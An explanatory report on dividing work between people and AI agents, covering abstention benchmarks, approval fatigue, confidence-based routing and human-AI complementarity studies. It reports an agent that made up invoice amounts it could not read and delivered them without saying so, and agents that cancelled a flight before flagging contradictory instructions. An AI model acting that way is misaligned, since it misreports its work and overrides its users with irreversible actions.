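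Sometimes the reason to stop appears only after work has begun. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair and refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a file's date that contradicts the official register. A model passed a pair only if it got both tasks right, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero.

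Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have stopped. Newer models may do better, but getting better at one did not reliably mean getting better at the other. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, where models got an average of 28% of pairs correct. This is a problem for Mara, because most of her 30 difficult invoices are in the queue due to conflicting records.

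The stakes had little effect on how often models correctly held back. They did so in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only required a report. A sensible rule for when to ask and when to act would make them more cautious about tasks that change something. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already received the warning sign from one of its tools.

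### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Many products make the agent request permission before each action rather than letting the model decide when to ask, and users can switch these prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used this choice in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

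Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures are consistent with this but don't show that these users catch more mistakes. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while someone on automatic approval has to interrupt it, so part of the rise in interruptions may reflect a different way of stopping the agent. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten.

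Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or get approval (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Claude might have been able to ask for some of that context, but Anthropic's data can't show whether it asked at the right moments. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and about half of the actions were in software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo.

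### What frequent prompts do to attention

A permission prompt changes what happens only when the user says no. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which testers refused 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

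An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, and the testers, who were not risking their own files, may have been less careful than real users. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default on several plans, so the February approval rates reflect an older setup.

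In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions as they came up approved 40% of the ones that overreached. Among the first 94 participants, those who relied on rules they had written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

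*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an approval prompt can describe an action completely and still leave out information the reviewer needs. A payment to a new bank account looks ordinary unless Mara can also see that the request to change the account came from an unfamiliar email address.

Each question therefore makes the user less likely to read the next one carefully, and the basic rule doesn't account for this. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that referring every risky action to the reviewer can be less safe than referring fewer. The result comes from a model rather than a study of people, but the testers' declining refusals are what the model would predict.

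Approvals from a tired person also mislead an agent about what that person wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. If Mara would approve everything whatever her aim, the agent can't learn anything about her aim from her clicks. An agent that treats each click as a deliberate choice will still become more confident that it knows her aim, and under the ask-or-act rule it will then stop asking.

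People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests, although plans may give them more to disagree with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to approving every action, along with flagging irreversible steps and having agents report their uncertainty. Mara's agent could show her one plan for the overcharges and save separate warnings for the three new bank accounts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output. Her employer could use a harmless test invoice with altered bank details to check whether she still reads those warnings.

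## How to divide tasks between people and agents

When Mara's agent asks her a question, it gives her one decision to make. Somebody also has to decide which invoices, and which steps in handling them, to assign to her. Engineers call this *function allocation*.

### Lists and levels

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. It listed people as better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling the right fact at the right moment and using judgement, and machines as better at responding quickly, doing repetitive work, calculating and doing many things at once. Designers concluded from the list that each task should go to whichever does it better.

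Fitts's list is out of date, because a language model recognises patterns, recalls facts and improvises, all of which Fitts assigned to people. Any replacement list would need revising with every new model. A list also offers only two options for each task, person or machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level 10 it decides and acts alone.

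Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added in 2000 that a task can have a different level at each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For one of Mara's overcharges, the agent might collect and compare the records by itself, propose a response for her to approve, and then send the letter without her help. Parasuraman and colleagues were more cautious about high levels for choosing an action than for the first two stages, at least where a mistake could be serious.

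Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that automation changes the work itself. It gives people new tasks, such as setting up the machine and working out what it has just done, and new ways to fail. They therefore objected to the assumption behind lists and levels that a machine can take over one part of the work and leave the rest unchanged.

Office work with AI shows the same effect. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded the screens of 48 hired professionals on 16 tasks and let them use any tools they liked. About a quarter used AI. Those who used it for a single step worked much as people without AI did, but 24.3% faster. Those who gave it the whole task switched from building things to reviewing and debugging them, and were 17.7% slower than people without AI. The slowdown is weak evidence, because the reported proportions imply that only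 about three of the 48 were in this group, and they may have been less expert to begin with. The shift to reviewing and debugging is easier to believe. A fair comparison of ways to divide a task has to include the checking that each one requires.

### Comparative advantage

Giving each task to whoever does it better can also waste time. Suppose that in an hour the agent can process 60 matching invoices or resolve 6 disputes, while Mara can process 12 or resolve 4. The agent is faster at both. But in the time it takes to resolve one dispute, the agent could process 10 matching invoices, while Mara could process only 3 in the time she takes. Economists say she has a *comparative advantage* in disputes.

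Suppose the office needs four disputes resolved this hour. If the agent resolves them, it has 20 minutes left, enough to process 20 matching invoices. Mara processes another 12, for a total of 32. If Mara resolves the disputes instead, the agent processes 60 matching invoices.

The argument works only while the agent's time is scarce. If a vendor can start a second copy of the agent for a few cents, that copy can handle the disputes and Mara can spend her hour on something else. In some places, agent time is expensive enough to ration. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent time a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Processing invoices costs far less. The useful comparison for Mara's employer is the cost per invoice under each arrangement, including the cost of mistakes.

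### Four arrangements for one queue

Suppose an error costs the company $100 on average. The expected cost of an invoice is then

cost = labour + agent's fee + error rate × loss per error

Mara spends five minutes on each invoice, which costs $3 in labour, and gets 2% of them wrong. The agent costs $0.10 per invoice and gets 6% wrong. Mara could also quickly check the agent's work, which costs $1 per invoice and catches half its errors. Or the company could use *routing*, where the agent looks at every invoice, keeps the 80% it is sure of, and passes the rest to Mara. The agent then gets 1% of its share wrong, while Mara gets 4% of hers wrong because they are the hard ones.

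| Arrangement | Calculation at $100 per error | Cost at $100 | Cost at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara alone | 3.00 + 0.02 × 100 | $5.00 | $23.00 |
| Agent alone | 0.10 + 0.06 × 100 | $6.10 | $60.10 |
| Agent, then a check | 0.10 + 1.00 + 0.03 × 100 | $4.10 | $31.10 |
| Routing | 0.10 + 0.8 × (0.01 × 100) + 0.2 × (3.00 + 0.04 × 100) | $2.30 | $16.70 |

The ranking depends on how much an error costs. If an error costs less than about $14, the agent should work alone, since even routing costs more in Mara's time than it saves. If an error costs more than $190, the quick check is no longer good enough, and Mara does better doing the task by hand.

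Routing beats Mara working alone, however serious an error would be, because it uses less of her time and produces fewer errors, 1.6% against 2%. The figures imply that the agent would get 26% of the hard invoices wrong and Mara would get 1.5% of the easy ones wrong, probably from boredom. Routing gives each of them the invoices on which the other does worse. They never work on the same invoice, so this gain doesn't depend on whether a person and an agent do better together on a single case than either does alone.

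From a queue of 200 invoices, Mara would receive 40 and spend a little over three hours on them, down from almost 17 hours. The calculation assumes she stays good at hard invoices without practising on easy ones, and it does not account for which ones she would like to keep.

### What routing requires of the agent's confidence

All of the saving comes from sorting the invoices by the agent's confidence. If that confidence carried no information, the agent would keep a random 80% of the invoices and get 6% of them wrong, while Mara would get an ordinary mixture. The cost would be $5.90, more than if she did everything by hand. Even moderately underestimating the agent's error rate matters. If the agent were wrong on 3.25% of its high-confidence invoices instead of 1%, routing would cost $4.10, the same as the quick check.

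The agent's confidence scores therefore have to rank the invoices roughly correctly, so that those with higher scores contain fewer errors. The scores themselves can be inaccurate, because the owner can correct them using past results. If an agent reports 99% whenever it is right nine times in ten, its owner can relabel those scores as 90%. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) did this for GPT-4o by sorting its scores into 200 bins and replacing each score with the true frequency in its bin. The same method can correct the overconfidence that Matsnev measured in agents, provided their more confident answers are also more often right.

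*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a common set-up in which one model writes an answer and a second model scores it between 0 and 1. An answer that reaches a threshold goes out without human review. Otherwise the first model tries again, and after a fixed number of failures the task goes to a human expert. Cho and Sun prove that lowering the threshold or allowing more attempts never reduces the share of answers that go out without review. But the error rate among those answers can move in either direction, so a stricter threshold can raise it.

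Their solution is for experts to grade a sample of the answers that a given rule would release. If the company tolerates an error rate of α and the experts find B errors among R answers, the test is

p = P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B)

Here p is the probability of finding so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α, and Bin(R, α) is the number of errors in R independent answers at that rate. A very small p is evidence that the rule is safe. Testing many rules at once makes it more likely that a bad rule will pass by luck, so Cho and Sun correct for the number of tests. The company then adopts the approved rule that releases the most answers.

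They tried this on questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%. As the experts graded more answers, the share of questions that the AI could handle alone rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, with errors in about 1.20% of the released answers. Simply releasing answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% tolerance or automated at most 1.30% of the questions. The 80% in Mara's example looks optimistic compared with these figures, although matching an invoice to an order is probably easier than answering questions about company accounts.

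The grading also takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a single rule has an error rate below 5%, Mara would have to check 59 released invoices and find no mistakes. To show that it is below 1%, the rate in the example, she would need 299, which is more than her whole queue. The guarantee also holds only if the two models stay the same after the test, so if a vendor replaces the underlying model, Mara has to start again.

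### When to defer to the person

A rule based only on the agent's confidence ignores how accurate the person is. The agent should pass on a case only if the errors this avoids would cost more than the person's time. If Mara's time costs $3 per invoice and each error costs $100, she should get an invoice when the agent is more than 3 percentage points likelier than she is to get it wrong. If each error costs $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.3 points. A skilful forgery might fool both of them equally often. Sending it to Mara would then cost $3 without improving accuracy, and the money would be better spent on phoning the supplier.

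Computer scientists use the term *learning to defer* for training a system to decide when to answer and when to leave a case to an expert. Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained such systems on data about experts' decisions. Agarwal and colleagues criticize this approach for treating the person's accuracy as fixed, when people change their beliefs and effort depending on which cases they receive and what information the AI gives them.

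Agarwal and colleagues therefore measured the response directly. In their first experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and for each statement they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers used the results to calculate how accurate different arrangements would be.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
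| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without help | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decided alone whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. People helped with the statements in between. When the AI rated a statement at 50%, they were right 62% of the time. Dividing the statements this way produced 1.5 of the 1.8 points by which the best arrangement beat the AI alone, and showing people the estimate added almost nothing. A second experiment tested every arrangement in the table except the AI alone, and each result came within 1.6 points of the prediction.

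GPT-4o is an old model, and when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement still sent some statements to people, but far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This is a serious argument against keeping people in the process for the sake of accuracy. It applies most clearly to questions like these, where the answer is on a public website and the person knows nothing that the AI could not find out. It applies less clearly when the person knows something the AI may be unable to find, such as what Mara promised a supplier in March, which may not be written down anywhere.

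In all of these schemes the system sorts the cases, but in most offices a person decides what to hand over. Cho and Sun cite work by Fügener and colleagues in which people misjudged their own ability relative to the AI's. People also can't see everything that matters about a case. According to *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025), people sort cases into categories and delegate by category, and this changes which agent is the best choice. If Mara never hands over invoices from abroad, making the agent better at them has no benefit.

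### Dividing a task into steps

Routing gives each invoice to either a person or an agent, but an office can also split the work on a single invoice. To find natural places to split tasks, Wang and colleagues gave four agent systems the same 16 tasks as their 48 professionals. The agents mostly followed the same broad steps as the people, with 83% of steps matching, but they wrote programs for nearly everything, including logos and slides, where people clicked and dragged.

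On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. Two of the systems cost an average of $0.94 and $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for the people. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and some of the failures would be hard to catch. One agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Routing doubtful cases to people wouldn't catch this kind of failure, because the agent never marks the case as doubtful.

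Wang and colleagues suggest dividing work by how *programmable* each step is:

- A program can reliably do a readily programmable step, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, so the agent should take it.
- For a half-programmable step, such as designing a logo, a program could do the job in principle, but the tools people use offer no direct way to write one.
- A less programmable step depends on looking at things, as reading a crumpled receipt does, and people were more reliable at it.

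In the paper's one demonstration, an agent failed a data analysis task because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

These were 2025 models, so their weakness with images is little guide to what an agent can read now. The three categories have the same problem as Fitts's list, since they describe what machines were good at in a particular year. Splitting a task into steps and deciding whether a person or an agent should do each one is likely to remain useful for longer.

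The right split can also change as the person learns. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Weiss (2026) recommends that an expert start with close instruction, because much of what they know about the task is hard to put into words. They can delegate once they have learned to describe it. Mara might go through ten overcharges with the agent, notice which suggestions she rejects, and then write a policy for it to follow.

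### When partial automation costs least

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mix of human and machine work may often be permanent, even as agents become more accurate. AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, but each improvement costs more than the last. A firm should stop paying for accuracy when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would save, and leave the remaining work to people.

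Suppose each halving of the agent's error rate multiplies its fee by ten, so an agent with 6% errors costs $0.10 per invoice, one with 3% costs $1 and one with 1.5% costs $10. If each error costs $100 and nobody checks the agent's work, the totals per invoice are $6.10, $4.00 and $11.50, so the company should choose the 3% agent. It would do better still to use the $0.10 agent and route the hard invoices to Mara, for a total of $2.30 per invoice.

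Li and colleagues estimated the real trade-off for computer vision, software that interprets images, across 420 tasks in 263 occupations. They used a survey of 3,778 experts to determine how accurate each task has to be. They converted accuracy into hours saved by measuring how much uncertainty the AI leaves for a person to resolve. For firms that develop their own systems, it was worth the cost to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. It was worth giving the AI a large share of simple tasks but only a small share of complicated ones.

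Their own results give some reason to doubt that partial automation will last everywhere. When many firms share one system, each pays only a small part of the development cost, so the share of the task worth automating rises sharply. Firms that adopt such a system typically leave people only a small part of the task. Mara's employer is in this position because it rents its agent. Prices also fall. If the invented fees dropped a hundredfold, the agent with 1.5% errors would cost $0.10 and the total would be $1.60, less than the cost of routing with the old agent. The rising cost of accuracy explains why a firm stops automating where it does this year, but it is a much weaker guide to where the firm will stop in five years.

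### Authority, accountability and reversibility

Error rates are only one reason to give a step to a person. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent runs the whole task and calls on a person for a capability, a piece of information or the authority to decide. Thirty-two people used it to plan trips or outline stories. They did better than when they led the work and used the AI as a tool, and on the task that suited the AI they also found the work less demanding. Each attempt at a task lasted only 15 minutes and nobody's money was at stake. Still, all three reasons for calling on a person apply in Mara's office. She can phone a supplier who won't talk to a machine, she knows about the promise in March, and the company has authorised her, not the agent, to approve a new bank account.

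The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists further task traits that should affect who does the work. Two matter especially for payments. *Verifiability* is how easily someone can check the result. If checking is easy, the person needs little trust in the agent, but if it is hard, they need either a very trustworthy agent or extensive supervision. *Reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects. The paper recommends tighter control and clearer limits on liability for actions that are hard to undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, than for a draft.

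Applied to Mara's queue, these traits separate tasks that an average error rate would lump together.

| Task | Checking the result | Undoing a mistake | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a matching invoice | Cheap: compare order and delivery record | Usually possible on the next invoice | Agent pays, Mara checks a sample |
| Write to a supplier about an overcharge | Cheap: read the letter | Easy until it goes out | Agent drafts, Mara sends |
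| Accept a small overcharge to keep a supplier | Hard: depends on what the company wants | Partly possible | Mara decides |
| Pay into a new bank account | Needs a phone call | Often impossible | Mara phones and approves |

Close supervision can cost so much that a person becomes the cheaper choice, as the paper notes for high-stakes work. In the invoice example, Mara alone costs less than the agent with a check when each error costs $1,000. The number of agents that one person can watch also limits supervision. Management researchers call this number the *span of control*, and nobody has established it for AI agents. Still, at busy times, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

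Accountability also affects who should set the routing threshold. Mara's employer should set it because the employer pays for the agent's errors, whereas the vendor earns a fee for every invoice the agent completes without her and so gains from a low threshold. The employer also has to decide whose losses to count. If the $100 covers only the company's own money, wrongly refusing to pay a small supplier doesn't count as an error, and a calculation that looks neutral makes the agent serve the company's aims over the supplier's.

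### How people and agents divide work in practice

The best evidence on how people choose to divide work with agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

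A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction. It took about eight when the user kept control of execution and about sixteen when Claude also did most of the planning. Claude took about five actions per instruction from novices in the subject and twelve from experts. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, and users with intermediate knowledge or better in 28% to 33%. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, and knowledge of the subject mattered more than having a job in software.

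So the same agent can usefully take on more work for a person who knows the field. But the evidence is partly circular, because the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons might have made its user look more expert. The 70% figure excludes automated use with no person in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as substantial, so people's share of planning across all use is probably lower.

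AI research shows a similar split. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and August 2026 OpenAI's researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks, but agents still rarely did high-level planning. How often agents succeed depends on the type of work. The company's November report, *The jagged frontier*, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for code that serves models to users. By broader category, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The code that serves models is as programmable as any work, so programmability alone is a poor guide to what an agent will do well.

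Researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models. But some who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas in conversation with the agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

Using these success rates directly to decide what to delegate would be a mistake. OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegated, according to Infobae. People tend to delegate what they expect to go well, so the 79% success rate for the monitoring tasks researchers delegated may not hold for the rest. Mara's employer would have the same problem with its own records, which show how the agent performs on the invoices it keeps but not how it would perform on the ones it passes on. To find out whether Mara still needs to see those,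 the company would have to let the agent draft answers to some of them before she starts, then compare its answers with hers.

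## When a person and an agent together do better than either alone

If Mara's employer compares the agent's answers with hers, it will learn how accurate each of them is alone, but not how accurate they would be on the same invoice, with the agent proposing an answer and Mara deciding. The employer doesn't need to know this for invoices that go to only one of them. But Mara also reviews the agent's drafts and acts on its advice, and then the result depends on what she does with them.

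*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

L_team < min(L_person, L_AI)

where each L measures the errors made on the same set of cases. Many studies report something weaker, that people do better with an AI than without one. If Mara gets 80% of invoices right by herself and 84% with the agent's advice, the agent has helped her. But if the agent gets 85% right alone, the company would have had fewer errors without her. The weaker result is enough where the law or company policy requires a person to decide. It gives no reason to keep a person in the process for the sake of accuracy.

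### Why shared errors matter

Suppose Mara judges 80% of invoices correctly and the agent judges 85% correctly, and the only choices are to pay an invoice or hold it. When the two agree, the team takes the shared answer. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the team can gain only by choosing well between their answers.

The team can gain more over the agent alone when Mara and the agent make different mistakes. If both are wrong on 12% of invoices, only Mara is wrong on 8% and only the agent on 3%. They disagree on 11% and are both right on 77%. If the team picks the right side in a share *q* of the disagreements, its accuracy is 0.77 + 0.11*q*, which exceeds the agent's 0.85 only when *q* is above 0.08/0.11, or about 73%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 3% of invoices, and the threshold falls to 59%.

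| | Both wrong on 12% | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 77% | 68% |
| Only the agent right | 8% | 17% |
| Only Mara right | 3% | 12% |
| Disagreements | 11% | 29% |
| Disagreements the team must get right to beat the agent | 73% | 59% |
| Accuracy if it gets them all right | 88% | 97% |

The thresholds are the shares the team would get right by always siding with the agent. Mara therefore adds accuracy only if she can tell when the agent is wrong well enough to beat always trusting it. Tossing a coin in each disagreement would give 82.5% accuracy in both columns, which is worse than the agent alone.

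A less accurate agent can therefore be the better partner. Suppose Mara picks the right side in 75% of disagreements. The team gets 85.3% right with the 85% agent that shares most of her mistakes, but 88% with an agent that is only 80% accurate and whose errors are independent of hers.

People and AI systems often share errors because they use the same information. If Mara and the agent both look only at the invoice, a good forgery will fool both. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much one party could add to the other. If D is what one party already decides and V is some further information, the value of V is

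R(D and V) − R(D)

where R is the best average payoff that a perfectly rational decision-maker could get from the information in brackets. The promise that Mara made to a supplier in March has a high value if the agent's decisions take no account of it, and none if the agent has already found it in her email. In an online experiment, people improved more on their unaided decisions when the AI's predictions contained more information that they weren't already using. That comparison is with people alone, so it doesn't establish complementarity, but it does suggest choosing an agent partly for what it knows that its user doesn't.

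### Two sets of formal conditions

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a limit on how correlated the two parties' errors can be if the team is to beat the better party. The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and about 0.63 in the first column of the table. Above the limit, they argue, no rule that produces a team answer from the two parties' answers and confidence levels can beat the better party, because most disagreements are then cases in which both are unsure and confidence doesn't indicate who is right.

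The result assumes that each party's confidence comes from a noisy signal with a bell-shaped distribution, which has the same spread whichever answer is correct. It also leaves out discussion, which might lead Mara and the agent to an answer neither had at first, such as paying part of an invoice. The paper's rule of thumb, that the limit roughly equals the two parties' accuracy, needs more caution because its derivation holds only when both are barely better than chance. The paper nevertheless applies it to pairs that are 75% or 80% accurate. For two equally accurate parties, the underlying formula reduces to *a*²/(1 − *a*), where *a* is their accuracy. This gives a limit of 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 3.2 at 80%, which rules nothing out because no correlation can exceed 1. The general idea has better support. Among 4,000 pairs of a person and an AI classifying images, those below the estimated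 limit gained 4.2 percentage points on average over the better party, and those above it gained almost nothing.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, need fewer assumptions. The question must have two possible answers, one of them correct, but the person, the AI and the team can reach their decisions in any way. If the team always accepts an answer on which both agree, complementarity holds exactly when two conditions do:

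- when the team sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong;
- when the team sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

The proof consists mostly of counting cases. Compared with the AI alone, the team gains a case each time it rightly overrules the AI and loses one each time it wrongly does so. The team therefore beats the AI if it overrules it rightly more often than wrongly. If the AI is more accurate than the person, meeting this condition means the team beats the person too.

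Meeting that condition is harder than it sounds. In the first column of the table, the agent is right in eight of every eleven disagreements. If Mara judges 70% of disagreements correctly, regardless of whether she or the agent is right, then in 100 invoices she rightly overrules the agent 2.1 times and wrongly overrules it 2.4 times, so the team does slightly worse than the agent alone. If she judges 80% correctly, she rightly overrules it 2.4 times and wrongly overrules it 1.6 times, so the team does better.

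Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Rightly overruled the AI | Wrongly overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
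| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The last three achieved complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who seem to have mostly trusted themselves too much. By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, clinicians in these four studies kept a wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI was right, but gave up a right answer only 14% of the time when the AI was wrong. This is a different problem from the "dominance trap" they describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. All four studies used a simulated AI, however, and clinicians may respond differently to a real one they have used for months.

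Like the definition, these conditions can be checked only once the correct answers are known, so Mara can't use them to decide whether to trust the agent on the invoice in front of her. Ferrario and colleagues stress this limit. They add that complementarity is relative, so two poor performers can achieve it by doing slightly better together, and that it doesn't account for the size of the gain or its cost. If Mara spends an extra hour a day to raise accuracy from 85.0% to 85.2%, the team meets the definition, but the company probably loses money.

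### What experiments have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

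| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| – when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| – when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| – when creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two alone would have done better still. Two experiments with the same set-up illustrate how the result can depend on which of them is better at the task. In sorting pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Another part of the explanation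 is that a stronger AI is right in most disagreements, so people have to be very selective about overruling it to improve on its accuracy.

The positive figure for creative work is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between it and the figure for fixed choices probably isn't. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. The +0.64 figure also shows signs of publication bias, so it may overstate how much AI helped people.

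These experiments are now mostly out of date. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received an AI's output and made the final decision, and only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. None of the AI was as capable as a current agent. But Agarwal and colleagues' recalculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which people added almost nothing, suggests that the pattern for strong AI still holds.

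Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful reading of the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They point out that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them which answers had been correct. Without that feedback, people can't learn when an AI is reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions with feedback. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the average *g* was +0.30 when people had both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, and −0.31 when they had explanations but no feedback.

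The +0.30 comes from just 24 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. None of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. The idea is still plausible, and it suggests a problem for Mara. She finds out quickly if a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice, but she may never hear about an overcharge that she and the agent both missed.

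### Testing agents on open-ended work

Developers usually test agents on open-ended work, such as drafting a report or planning a trip, by giving them complete instructions, leaving them alone and grading the result. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* criticizes this approach because people's goals are often incomplete at the start and change along the way. It proposes measuring *collaborative effort scaling*, meaning how much more useful an agent becomes as its user puts in more effort. Suppose one agent's first draft scores 80 and never improves, while another's starts at 70 and reaches 95 after three comments from the user. A test of agents working alone would rank the first agent higher, even though most users would be better off with the second.

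*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind. A person and an agent share a workspace, where either can edit the document or send a message at any time. The tasks were planning trips, writing the literature review section of a paper, and analysing tables of data. When real users judged the results, the best collaborative agents beat agents working alone in 86% of comparisons for trips, 74% for data and 66% for literature reviews. Communication broke down in 65% of the sessions with real people. The agents ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o.

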